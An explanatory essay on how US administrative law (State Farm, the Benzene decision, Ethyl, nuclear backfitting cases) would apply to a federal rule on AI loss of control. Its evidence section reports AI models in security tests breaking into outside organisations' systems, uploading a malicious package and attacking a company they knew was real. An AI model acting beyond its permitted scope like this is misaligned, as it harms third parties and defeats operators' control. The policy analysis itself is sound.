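# US Administrative Law on Uncertain, Low-Probability Catastrophic Risks, and Its Application to AI Loss of Control

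## How federal agencies make safety rules and how courts review them

Administrative law governs what federal agencies may do, what procedures they must follow and when courts can overturn their decisions. It covers most American safety regulation. Agencies usually write safety rules after people have died, and they can cite those deaths to justify the rules. A catastrophe that has never happened is harder to regulate, because the agency must use an estimate of the risk to justify imposing costs now. A current example is the possibility that AI systems might escape human control. To address it, an agency would have to meet legal standards that courts and presidents developed for other dangers, such as toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors and car crashes.

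### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, and no agency has general authority to make the country safer. LSU Law's *Notice-and-Comment Rule Making* gives the example of Congress directing the Food and Drug Administration to stop the sale of food packed in insanitary conditions. The agency then has to define "insanitary", down to how many insect parts a pound of butter may contain. A rule that an agency properly makes under such a statute has the same force as an act of Congress.

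Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, agencies ordinarily make rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. LSU Law's *Federal Administrative Procedure Act*, which reproduces the text, shows that this notice must cite the legal authority for the rule. Anyone may then send in written data, views or arguments. The agency considers them and issues a final rule, which must include a statement of its basis and purpose. ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies agency procedure, describes this statement as concise and general. In practice the statements are rarely concise, because courts expect an agency to answer the significant comments. A company considering a lawsuit will use the comment period to put its objections and data on file. The proposal, the comments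 and the answers make up most of the record that a judge later reads. The Act exempts some matters from these requirements, including military and foreign affairs functions.

A safety rule then has to get past four questions, and the people who ask them differ.

- Does the statute grant the power? A court has the last word. Under Chevron deference, from 1984 to 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute; they now interpret the statute for themselves.
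- Does the risk meet the statute's threshold? Some safety statutes allow a rule only against risks of a certain kind or size, and courts enforce the limit. The workplace safety agency, for instance, must find a "significant risk" before it sets a health standard.
- Do the benefits justify the costs? The White House asks this of significant rules before agencies issue them, through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). A court may ask it too, if the statute makes costs relevant or the agency has rested its decision on them.
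- Is the reasoning sound? White House reviewers read the agency's reasoning, but only a court can strike down a finished rule because the reasoning is bad.

An agency that loses in court because it explained a rule inadequately can often write a better explanation and issue much the same rule again, but an agency that lacked authority for the rule generally needs a new statute.

### State Farm and the test for sound reasoning

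The APA requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on what this requires of agencies is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned a car safety standard that the government had imposed, amended, rescinded and reimposed in about 60 rulemaking notices.

In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to start fitting passive restraints, meaning either airbags or seatbelts that fasten themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It had assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of new cars, and owners could detach most of those belts once and leave them detached. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict even a five-percentage-point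 rise in belt use. The standard would cost about $1 billion, which the agency considered too much for such an uncertain benefit. It withdrew the requirement before it took effect, and insurers sued.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags, the obvious alternative if detachable belts would not work. The agency had not written one sentence about that option. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons in court for rejecting it, but the justices would not consider them, because a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency itself gave.

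The Court split five to four on the automatic belts. Surveys of drivers who already had them found usage more than double that of manual belts. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the buyers were unusual and their cars had ignition interlocks, which keep a car from starting while the belt is undone. The majority thought the agency was entitled to do this. But discounting the surveys left NHTSA without reliable evidence that usage would rise, and that lack of evidence did not show that usage would not rise. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so inertia favoured the automatic belt. NHTSA had not addressed this. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four in the minority, found the agency's explanation adequate, "while by no means a model".

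Under this narrow standard, judges may not substitute their own judgement for the agency's. They check whether the agency examined the relevant data and drew a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, overlooked an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. It also normally fails if its decision is too implausible to be explained by a difference of view or by the agency's expertise.

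The opinion's short passage on uncertainty is its most useful part for a risk that nobody can measure. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an agency may decline to issue a safety standard because it doubts the benefits, and may revoke one over serious doubts if the record supports them. It also accepted that data often fail to settle a question and that the agency must then use judgement. But it rejected the carmakers' argument that "substantial uncertainty" about whether a rule would work was enough by itself to justify dropping it. The agency must explain the evidence it has, and generally must say why it is acting before it looks for more. An agency could therefore regulate AI without proof that a catastrophe is coming, and a later administration could repeal the rule without proof of safety, but both would have to justify their decisions from the record.

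### Changing course, and evidence that nobody can get

Policy on a contested risk is likely to shift when the presidency changes hands. The main authority on such shifts is the Supreme Court's decision in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had for years tolerated isolated expletives on television. In 2004 it announced that a single expletive could be indecent, and it later applied that view to two awards shows Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. An appeals court found the FCC's explanation for the change inadequate, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4.

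Under Fox, an agency that changes its position must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy. It does not have to convince a court that these reasons are better than the old ones. It must give a more detailed justification when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or when people have relied heavily on the old policy. If an agency had found AI catastrophe too remote to regulate and then changed its mind, it would have to explain why it no longer accepted the earlier finding. Developers who had made large investments under the old policy would probably also argue that they had relied on it.

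Defenders of an AI rule would also want to cite Justice Scalia's answer to the appeals court, which had faulted the FCC for offering no evidence that a fleeting expletive does harm. Scalia wrote that only scant evidence can exist for some propositions, since nobody can run a multiyear study that deliberately exposes one group of children to indecent broadcasts and shields another. He distinguished requiring data that an agency can readily obtain, as in State Farm, from insisting on "obtaining the unobtainable".

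Nobody can run the experiment on AI catastrophe either, but the analogy is limited. Congress had already decided that indecent material harms children and had banned broadcasting it, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on that. An agency that regulated AI under a general safety statute would have no such judgement from Congress to rely on. It could also obtain a good deal of evidence about AI behaviour, including test results and incident logs, so a court could still fault it for failing to do so.

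### Risks with a count and risks without one

In 1982, 46,300 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents. With frequency data like this, analysts can calculate deaths per mile driven, compare cars with and without a safety device, and check their forecasts a few years later. They still need judgement, but only for a small part of the problem. The dispute in State Farm was over a forecast of how many drivers would leave their belts attached. The justices remarked that nobody doubted the benefits of wearing a seatbelt, and they contrasted this with their recent cases on workplace health.

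When an event has never happened, analysts have no past cases from which to calculate its probability. They can break the event into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply, or they can ask experts for a probability. Both methods depend on assumptions that opponents can attack one at a time, and no accident record will settle the argument soon. Near misses help somewhat because analysts can count them, but estimating the probability of a disaster from them still requires a theory of how often near misses become disasters.

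### The evidence on AI loss of control

Loss of control here means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and operators, and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. An agency that opened a rulemaking in December 2026 could cite near misses.

The main incidents come from security tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its own models had escaped an isolated test environment. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. In all four, the model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the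 public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming that the exercise covered it. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it usually kept going when Anthropic re-ran the episode. Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models explained away signs that they were on the real internet. It found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task, but conceded that its pre-release testing had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a separate test with internet access deliberately switched on. Mythos 5 took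 unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The agency would also have risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers the danger that misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, cause harm in high-stakes settings. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating of that danger from "very low" in February to "low", and that it attributed the change to the security incidents. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a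 best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light. METR worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

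This record contains neither a catastrophe nor a probability that experts agree on. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could verify or falsify. Two officials could read the same material and reach different conclusions. One would say that METR's main ground for reassurance is limited capability, and that developers are working hard to remove that limit. The other would say that the outside reviewers agree the risk is low, and that the four Claude break-ins needed a misconfigured test with the usual safeguards off, which a company can fix without a federal rule. Under State Farm, either official could probably write an explanation that survives review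 of the reasoning alone, because the standard leaves agencies so much room.

### The example rule

An invented rule with fixed figures makes the legal tests easier to compare. Suppose that a federal agency requires the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to test for loss of control, report the results and keep a working shutdown procedure. Call this the example rule. Its figures are invented too, and none of them is an estimate of the real risk:

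- The rule costs $1 billion a year.
- The catastrophe that the agency wants to prevent would kill one million Americans.
- Experts dispute the annual probability of that catastrophe without the rule, and their figures run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000.

Multiplying deaths by probability gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year at the high end and one at the low end. The high figure is about 2% of road deaths in 1982. Unlike road deaths, these deaths would almost never show up in the statistics, because the actual number would be zero in nearly every year, whichever expert was right.

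Waiting for data would not help much either. The chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe is about 99% if the true probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, and about 99.999% if it is 1 in 1,000,000. A decade without a catastrophe is only about 1% more likely under the lower probability than under the higher one, so it should barely change the mind of anyone who started out undecided. NHTSA could have surveyed more drivers. The agency behind the example rule could collect more test results and incident reports, including some that the rule itself would produce, but it could not observe the probability in dispute.

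The figures also don't show how much the rule would reduce the risk. Testing and a shutdown procedure might remove most of it or hardly any. The dispute over detachable seat belts was also about whether a safety measure would work once people had it. A real agency would have to defend an answer about how well the rule would work, or explain why it could act without one.

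## The Benzene decision and the significant-risk requirement

An agency can reason carefully and still lose in court if its statute covers only risks above a certain size and it has not shown that the risk is that large. The best-known example is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the Benzene decision. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a workplace limit on benzene, which both sides accepted was a carcinogen, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not found that the exposure it wanted to forbid posed a significant risk.

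Five justices voted against the rule but disagreed on why. Justice Stevens wrote a plurality opinion, which announces the result without majority support. Justice Powell joined most of it, Justice Rehnquist agreed only with the result, and four justices dissented.

### From 10 parts per million to 1

Benzene is a liquid used in motor fuel, solvents, detergents and pesticides. Breathing very high concentrations can kill within minutes, and persistent exposure above 25 to 40 parts per million (ppm) can damage the organs that make blood. In 1971 OSHA adopted an existing consensus limit of 10 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day.

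Evidence of a link with leukaemia grew over the next few years, but nearly all of it came from people who had breathed far more than that. Turkish shoemakers in one set of studies had worked in air containing 150 to 650 ppm of benzene. In 1977 the government's workplace health institute reported at least five times the expected leukaemia among workers at two Ohio plants, and suggested that their exposure had generally been 15 ppm or less. Hearings then revealed readings in the hundreds of ppm, and OSHA conceded that it could not link the extra cases to any particular exposure level. A Dow Chemical study did find leukaemia at low exposures. Three of the 594 workers studied had died of it, where 0.2 deaths would have been expected, and the three had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not treat this as proof, because the three had probably handled other carcinogens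 and none of the workers with much heavier exposure had died of leukaemia.

OSHA had no estimate of the risk at 10 ppm. It relied on its general policy for carcinogens, which assumed that no level was safe until someone proved otherwise and set the limit as low as industry could manage. When OSHA proposed cutting the limit to 1 ppm, it asked for comments on whether that was the lowest feasible level, not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. It issued the final rule in February 1978. OSHA estimated that employers would spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on operations in the first year, and about $34 million a year after that. The rule would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers.

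An industry witness calculated that the cut would prevent at most two deaths every six years, but admitted that he was working from "a lousy set of data". OSHA rejected his figure, partly because studies had recorded many actual deaths at higher exposures. It added that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. Its final argument, which lost it the case, was that with no safe level it had to choose the most protective limit anyway.

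### How the plurality found a threshold in the statute

The dispute concerned two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. One defines a workplace standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The other applies only to toxic materials and harmful physical agents. It directs the Secretary of Labor, who acts through OSHA, to set the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure.

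The government relied on the toxic-materials provision and read the definition as adding almost nothing to it. It argued that once OSHA had identified a carcinogen with no known safe level, the agency had to reduce exposure until any further cut would be technically impossible or would ruin the industry. The companies argued that the two provisions together required OSHA to show that benefits were roughly in line with costs.

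Stevens accepted neither position. He reasoned from the definition that if a standard has to be necessary to make a workplace safe, OSHA must first find that the workplace is unsafe. But "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. A workplace is therefore unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. A toxic-materials standard is a standard, so it has to meet the definition too. OSHA had not found a significant risk, and the plurality left the argument about costs and benefits for another case.

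He also worried about how much power the government's reading would give OSHA. Researchers had listed 2,415 potential workplace carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively concluded that 269 of them were proven. If any risk were enough to justify regulation, OSHA could impose enormous costs on industry after industry for little discernible benefit. The plurality would not assume that Congress had granted such "unprecedented power over American industry" without a clear mandate, and it suggested that such a broad grant might be unconstitutional. A similar argument later became the major questions doctrine. OSHA's own conduct also counted against it, because the agency was already ignoring risks that it thought insignificant. It had not required medical examinations for workers exposed to less than 0.5 ppm, although they were feasible, largely because the benefit was too small to justify the cost.

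### Burden of proof, and the latitude left to the agency

OSHA argued that industry should have to prove that some level of benzene was safe, because otherwise scientific uncertainty would force the agency to wait for workers to die. The plurality replied that whoever proposes a rule normally has to justify it. Congress sometimes reverses this burden, as it did by requiring pesticide manufacturers to establish that their products are safe, but it had not done so for workplace chemicals. OSHA therefore had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk.

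OSHA had to show that benzene exposure more likely than not posed a significant risk. A fairly small chance of death can be significant, so OSHA did not have to show that a worker would more likely than not get leukaemia.

The plurality left it mostly to OSHA to decide how large a risk must be to count as significant. It wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency had no duty to calculate an exact probability. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer "clearly could not be considered significant", it said, but if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, reasonable people could well consider that risk significant and act to reduce it. The plurality gave no rule for risks between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million. In a footnote,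 it accepted that deciding whether a given level of risk is significant is largely a policy judgement, and it left open how closely courts should review that judgement.

OSHA also did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could use conservative assumptions, risking too much protection for workers rather than too little, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions. It could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, to check its assumptions and gather evidence for a stricter limit later.

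Lawyers quote this passage more than any other in the case, yet only three justices endorsed it. Powell joined the parts of the opinion that derive the threshold from the statute, but not the part on burden of proof, which contains both illustrations.

### Powell, Rehnquist and Marshall

Justice Powell thought that OSHA had at least tried to meet the threshold. It had found that the hazard justified spending hundreds of millions of dollars, which he thought necessarily implied a finding that the risk was significant. He also thought that the statute did not always require OSHA to quantify the risk. If the evidence showed that no known method could produce a reasonable estimate, OSHA could rely on "the weight of expert testimony and opinion". He called the question close but agreed that this record fell short. He would also have required a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits,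 because an industry forced to spend heavily on one speculative risk may have less money to reduce others.

Rehnquist objected to the statute itself. He thought Congress had avoided a clear choice between weighing statistical lives against industrial resources and putting lives ahead of everything short of massive economic dislocation. Instead it wrote "feasible", which he called a "legislative mirage" because members of Congress with different aims could each see what they wanted in it. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give an agency lawmaking power without an intelligible principle to guide it, so he would have struck down the toxic-materials provision for every substance with no known or achievable safe level. No other justice joined him, but his objection would apply equally to a law that told an agency to reduce catastrophic AI risk "as far as feasible", and Congress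 would have to draft with it in mind.

Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused the plurality of inventing the threshold. He wrote that phrases like "reasonably necessary or appropriate" appear routinely in regulatory statutes, and that the Court had never before used one to override a more specific command, which here was that no employee should suffer material impairment. OSHA had heard 95 witnesses and gathered more than 50 volumes of evidence, and expert after expert had testified that nobody had shown any level of exposure to be safe. The uncertainty concerned how many lives the rule would save, and Marshall saw no reason why workers should bear the burden of it. If OSHA could not measure the risk, he argued, requiring numbers would either stop it from acting or push it to "deceive the public" with figures based on arbitrary assumptions.

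Stevens answered that OSHA had never shown it was unable to make a rough estimate, and that it had refused to make one at least partly because it believed only absolute safety was acceptable. This seems a fair reading of OSHA's explanation. But Marshall's reading fits the text of the statute better, since a command to protect every employee is hard to reconcile with tolerating small risks of death. The plurality's stronger argument is the practical one that an agency required to act on every trace of every carcinogen has no way to decide where to stop.

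Marshall also noted that OSHA could probably issue exactly the same rule if it reviewed the same evidence and concluded, on conservative assumptions, that the risk was significant. OSHA did later justify a benzene rule this way. Marshall also predicted that the Court would eventually abandon the plurality's approach, but it has not.

### Cotton dust, benzene again and 428 other substances

The question about costs came back within a year, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Cotton Dust decision. There was little doubt that cotton dust posed a significant risk. It causes byssinosis, or brown lung, and estimates in the record suggested that at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, about one in 12, had the most disabling form of the disease. OSHA's data showed that the disease became more common in step with the amount of dust. Even under the new limit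 for yarn mills, OSHA expected 13% of workers to develop at least a mild form, compared with 25% under the limit the industry preferred.

Justice Brennan, writing for five justices, rejected the industry's argument that OSHA also had to show that the benefits were worth the cost. He reasoned that "feasible" means "capable of being done", so Congress had put workers' health ahead of every consideration except those that would make protection unachievable. Congress had already weighed costs against benefits, and OSHA could not strike a different balance. Justice Powell, who had argued in the Benzene case for weighing costs, took no part in the decision.

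Under the two decisions, OSHA may not set an exposure limit for a risk below the significance threshold, however cheap compliance would be. If the risk is above the threshold, OSHA must make the limit as strict as technology and the industry's finances allow. What OSHA may or must do therefore depends mostly on whether a risk counts as significant, although the phrase "significant risk" never appears in the statute.

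In 1978, OSHA had lacked, among other things, a good record of how much benzene the workers who died had breathed. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), an epidemiological study published that April, estimated each worker's cumulative exposure from old air samples and filled the gaps by interpolation. Leukaemia deaths in the group were about 3.4 times the expected number, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.5 to 6.4. In September the agency issued a new standard, OSHA's *Benzene* (1987), which again cut the limit from 10 ppm to 1 and added a short-term limit of 5 ppm. This time it quantified the risk, estimating that 45 years of exposure at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers and that the new limit would reduce this to about 10.

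Both numbers are far above the plurality's one in a thousand. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because of feasibility, not because that level was safe. In *More lessons from early warnings* (The Synergist, 2016), a former safety director of the United Auto Workers put the level that carries a one-in-a-thousand risk at 0.15 ppm.

OSHA therefore adopted the rule nine years later than it could have, with the same main limit and a better explanation. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, another epidemiological study, estimated that about 9,600 workers were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm during the delay, and another 370 to more than 10 ppm. Defenders of the Benzene decision can say that OSHA eventually produced the risk estimate it should have produced at the start, while critics can say that the delay harmed workers and that the estimate did not change what employers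 had to do.

Estimating risks one chemical at a time is slow. By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 substance-specific health standards, and it calculated that reviewing the chemicals already in use at that pace would take decades. In 1989 it tried to catch up with a single rule setting exposure limits for 428 substances. It estimated that the rule as a whole would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

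Industry groups sued because they thought the limits had too little support, while the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, thought them too weak. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the whole rule in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992). The court let OSHA cover many substances in one rulemaking but required it to support each limit with its own evidence. For most substances, OSHA had summarised a few studies and declared the risk significant without estimating it or explaining its conclusion. The limit for bismuth telluride appeared to rest on one animal study that found almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. For aluminium welding fumes, OSHA cited no study at all. It had also used unexplained safety factors to set some limits well below the levels at which studies found harm. Elsewhere it had been too lenient,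 acknowledging that its new limit for vinyl bromide would leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers but saying it lacked the time to set a lower one.

Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the reasoning was "not incorrect" but the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate", because the court could have left the uncontroversial limits in place. In March 1993, OSHA resumed enforcing the older limits for these substances, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

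If an agency regulating AI under a statute like OSHA's issued one rule covering loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and justified it with a single estimate of lives saved, a court following the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning could require a separate finding for each hazard. Strong evidence about cyberattacks would then not make up for weak evidence about loss of control.

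### "Endanger" and other statutory thresholds

Four years before the Benzene decision, a lower court had read a different statute much more permissively. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. Lead was plainly poisonous, but people also absorbed it from food, water and paint, and no single study established how much harm came from car exhaust. A three-judge panel first ruled against the agency, but the full court reversed that ruling by five votes to four.

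Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that danger comes before harm, so a power to regulate what endangers people allows action before anyone can prove injury. The probability required varies with the severity of the harm, so a small chance of a very great harm can endanger the public just as a large chance of a lesser one can. When a statute is precautionary and the science is unsettled, he wrote, a court should not insist on step-by-step proof of cause and effect. The EPA could draw conclusions from suggestive studies, trends and theoretical projections, but could not act on hunches or wild guesses. In 1977 Congress amended the Act to cover pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, and the EPA later used similar wording for its finding on greenhouse gases.

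Ethyl's reasoning suits catastrophic risk much better than the Benzene plurality's because it explicitly includes severity. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a million deaths fits easily within Wright's description of danger. Whether a one-in-a-million chance would fit is less clear, since he left each combination of risk and harm to the facts of the case. Ethyl also has an important limit as a precedent, because lead had already poisoned people and doctors could measure it in their blood. The EPA was arguing about how much car exhaust added to a known harm, not about whether an unprecedented event would ever happen.

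Other statutes set other thresholds. Several, including the Consumer Product Safety Act, refer to an "unreasonable risk", which some courts have read to require weighing costs against benefits. Nuclear regulators apply a standard of "adequate protection". Congress could write any of these into an AI statute, or it could follow the pesticide law and make developers prove that their systems are safe. An agency relying on an existing statute would be bound by its threshold and by any limit on the kinds of danger it covers. The Supreme Court enforced such a limit against OSHA in 2022, when it blocked the agency's vaccine-or-test rule for large employers.

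### The example rule over a working life

OSHA usually measures risk over a working life of 45 years, and it has long treated the plurality's one in a thousand as a benchmark. Suppose that Congress gave an AI agency a statute with OSHA's wording, and that the agency issued the example rule under it. The catastrophe would kill one million people out of about 340 million, so each American would have about a 1 in 340 chance of dying in it. At the high estimate of the catastrophe's probability, 1 in 1,000 a year, one person's risk over 45 years would be:

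45 × (1/1,000) × (1/340) ≈ 0.00013, or about 0.13 in 1,000.

That is less than a seventh of the risk in the plurality's illustration. The individual risk at the low estimate, 1 in 1,000,000 a year, is a thousand times smaller than at the high estimate. Yet the expected toll at the high estimate is 1,000 deaths a year. The industry witness's figures imply that benzene was killing one worker every three years, and that each of the 30,000 workers he had in mind faced a risk of about 0.5 in 1,000 over a working life. At the high estimate, benzene therefore looks about four times as serious as the AI catastrophe in individual risk, but about 3,000 times less serious in expected deaths a year.

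The gap comes from the number of people exposed. Among 35,000 workers, a risk of one in a thousand over 45 years amounts to less than one death a year. A hazard spread evenly over the country would have to kill about 7,500 people a year to pose the same individual risk.

The plurality's other illustration, a one-in-a-billion risk of fatal cancer from a drink of water, has the same problem. Someone who drinks eight glasses a day takes about 131,000 drinks in 45 years. At that risk per drink, the person's total risk would be 0.13 in 1,000, the same as in the example rule, and about 1,000 people would die nationwide each year. Stevens was probably thinking of a single drink, but the "clearly" insignificant risk is as large as the risk of the catastrophe when both are measured for the same people over the same period.

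The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues in *Against 'Individual Risk'* (2005) that agencies should not base regulation on individual risk. He prefers population risk, meaning the number of deaths a hazard causes, or another measure that accounts for how many people are exposed. Marshall had similarly warned in a footnote that a test of risk to each employee could leave OSHA unable to regulate a substance that posed little danger to any one worker but would kill many. However, using individual risk protects small groups in very dangerous jobs, who would get low priority under a count of deaths, and it fits a statute that promises protection to every employee.

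The case law leaves room for either measure. The plurality cited a standard for coke ovens, where OSHA had calculated more than 200 excess deaths a year among 21,000 workers. The Eleventh Circuit observed that OSHA had met the requirement in the past by estimating either the number of workers likely to suffer or the risk to any particular worker. So the agency behind the example rule could argue that the risk amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, which any reasonable person would call significant. Developers would answer that the one-in-a-thousand figure describes the risk to an individual, and that any tiny risk looks large when multiplied by 340 million. The agency's argument seems better for an inherently national hazard, but no court has had to decide the question.

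Neither measure reflects that the deaths would happen together. A thousand separate deaths every year and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a million deaths give the same individual risk and the same expected toll. Most people would regard them differently, because a country can absorb the first and might not recover from the second. Individual risk is least suitable as a measure when a disaster is enormous but most people would survive it, and it works better the closer the catastrophe comes to killing everyone. If everyone died, each person's risk over 45 years would equal the chance that the catastrophe happened, which is about 44 in 1,000 at the high estimate.

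### Expert judgement as evidence

Whichever measure the agency chooses, the workplace statute requires it to support its numbers with "substantial evidence". Courts treat this as a somewhat stricter test than the arbitrary-and-capricious review in State Farm, but it is still not very strict. In the Cotton Dust case, Brennan repeated the usual definition, "such relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate". A finding can pass even if the same evidence would also support the opposite conclusion.

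Expert opinion can meet this test. Marshall quoted an earlier ruling that well-reasoned expert testimony may be substantial evidence by itself when first-hand evidence is unavailable and no empirical evidence contradicts it. He counted at least five justices, including himself and Powell, who would let OSHA regulate a risk that nobody could quantify. That is encouraging for an agency regulating AI, but those five split between a concurrence and a dissent, and the plurality expressly declined to say what findings expert testimony might support. The Eleventh Circuit later required at least an estimate of the risk and accepted assumptions only if they had some basis in reputable scientific evidence.

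Powell's approach would probably suit the agency best. The agency would first have to show that no available method could produce a reasonable estimate, and it could point out that the experts' figures differ by a factor of 1,000. Then it would have to show that the weight of expert opinion supports calling the risk significant. The developers would have a good reply, because the outside reviewers who examined Anthropic's risk report in 2026 agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from its models at the time was low. The agency would need experts who could explain why more capable models would pose a higher risk, and roughly how much higher.

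A judge would have to accept a larger inference from such testimony than from the benzene testimony. The benzene experts started from workers who had died at high exposures and inferred that lower exposures would kill fewer. AI experts would reason in the other direction, from break-ins that killed nobody to a disaster on a scale nobody has seen. The Eleventh Circuit would not let OSHA base a finding on unsupported assumptions about how harm changes with exposure, and a judge could easily apply the same objection to AI.

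The meaning of "more likely than not" is also unclear when the size of the risk is itself uncertain. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that the high estimate is right and a 90% chance that the low one is. On one view, the true risk is an unknown fact about the world, and it is probably tiny, so the agency fails the test. On the other view, which statisticians call Bayesian and Adler favours, a probability expresses how confident one should be given the evidence. The two estimates then combine into an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000, or roughly 100 expected deaths a year, and the agency can ask whether that is significant. The plurality's wording fits the first view more naturally, though the plurality softens the result by allowing conservative assumptions. More research can narrow the gap between the two views for a chemical, but the choice between them could decide a case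 about a catastrophe that has never happened.

The agency's safest argument may rest on the plurality's remark that OSHA could require tests below its exposure limit to check its assumptions and build a case for tightening the limit later. The companies in the Benzene case did not dispute OSHA's power to require monitoring in general. Much of the example rule similarly requires developers to test their models and report the results. The comparison is imperfect, because OSHA's monitoring supplemented a limit on a known carcinogen, and the justices did not decide how far such requirements could go. The duty to keep a working shutdown procedure is harder to defend on this ground, because it is meant to stop a catastrophe rather than to find out how likely one is.

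## Court review of unlikely nuclear accidents

Most American case law on improbable disasters comes from nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors that could kill thousands of people in a severe accident, but no American reactor has had an accident on that scale. Opponents of nuclear plants sued repeatedly, so judges had to decide how an agency may treat a small probability that nobody can measure well.

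The cases arise under two statutes. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC regulate reactors, including by refusing a licence or ordering safety improvements. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires all federal agencies to study and disclose the significant environmental effects of a major action before they take it, but does not require any particular decision. Of the six leading decisions, only *Union of Concerned Scientists* is about the power to regulate. Apart from some side claims, the other five concern only the duty to study, so an agency could not use any of them as authority for a safety rule.

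### Adequate protection, whatever it costs

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The main case on whether cost matters to that standard is the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987).

The dispute was over backfitting, which means making the owner of a licensed plant change its design, equipment or procedures. In 1985 the NRC decided to order a backfit only if it would make the plant substantially safer and the improvement justified the cost. It exempted changes that a plant needed to meet the existing standard of adequate protection, but it intended to weigh costs whenever it revised that standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the NRC could never consider costs in a backfitting decision.

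The judges rejected both positions and read the Act as having two tiers. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without considering cost, and must impose those requirements on every plant "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". Once a plant is adequately safe, the NRC may order further improvements and give their cost as much weight as it chooses.

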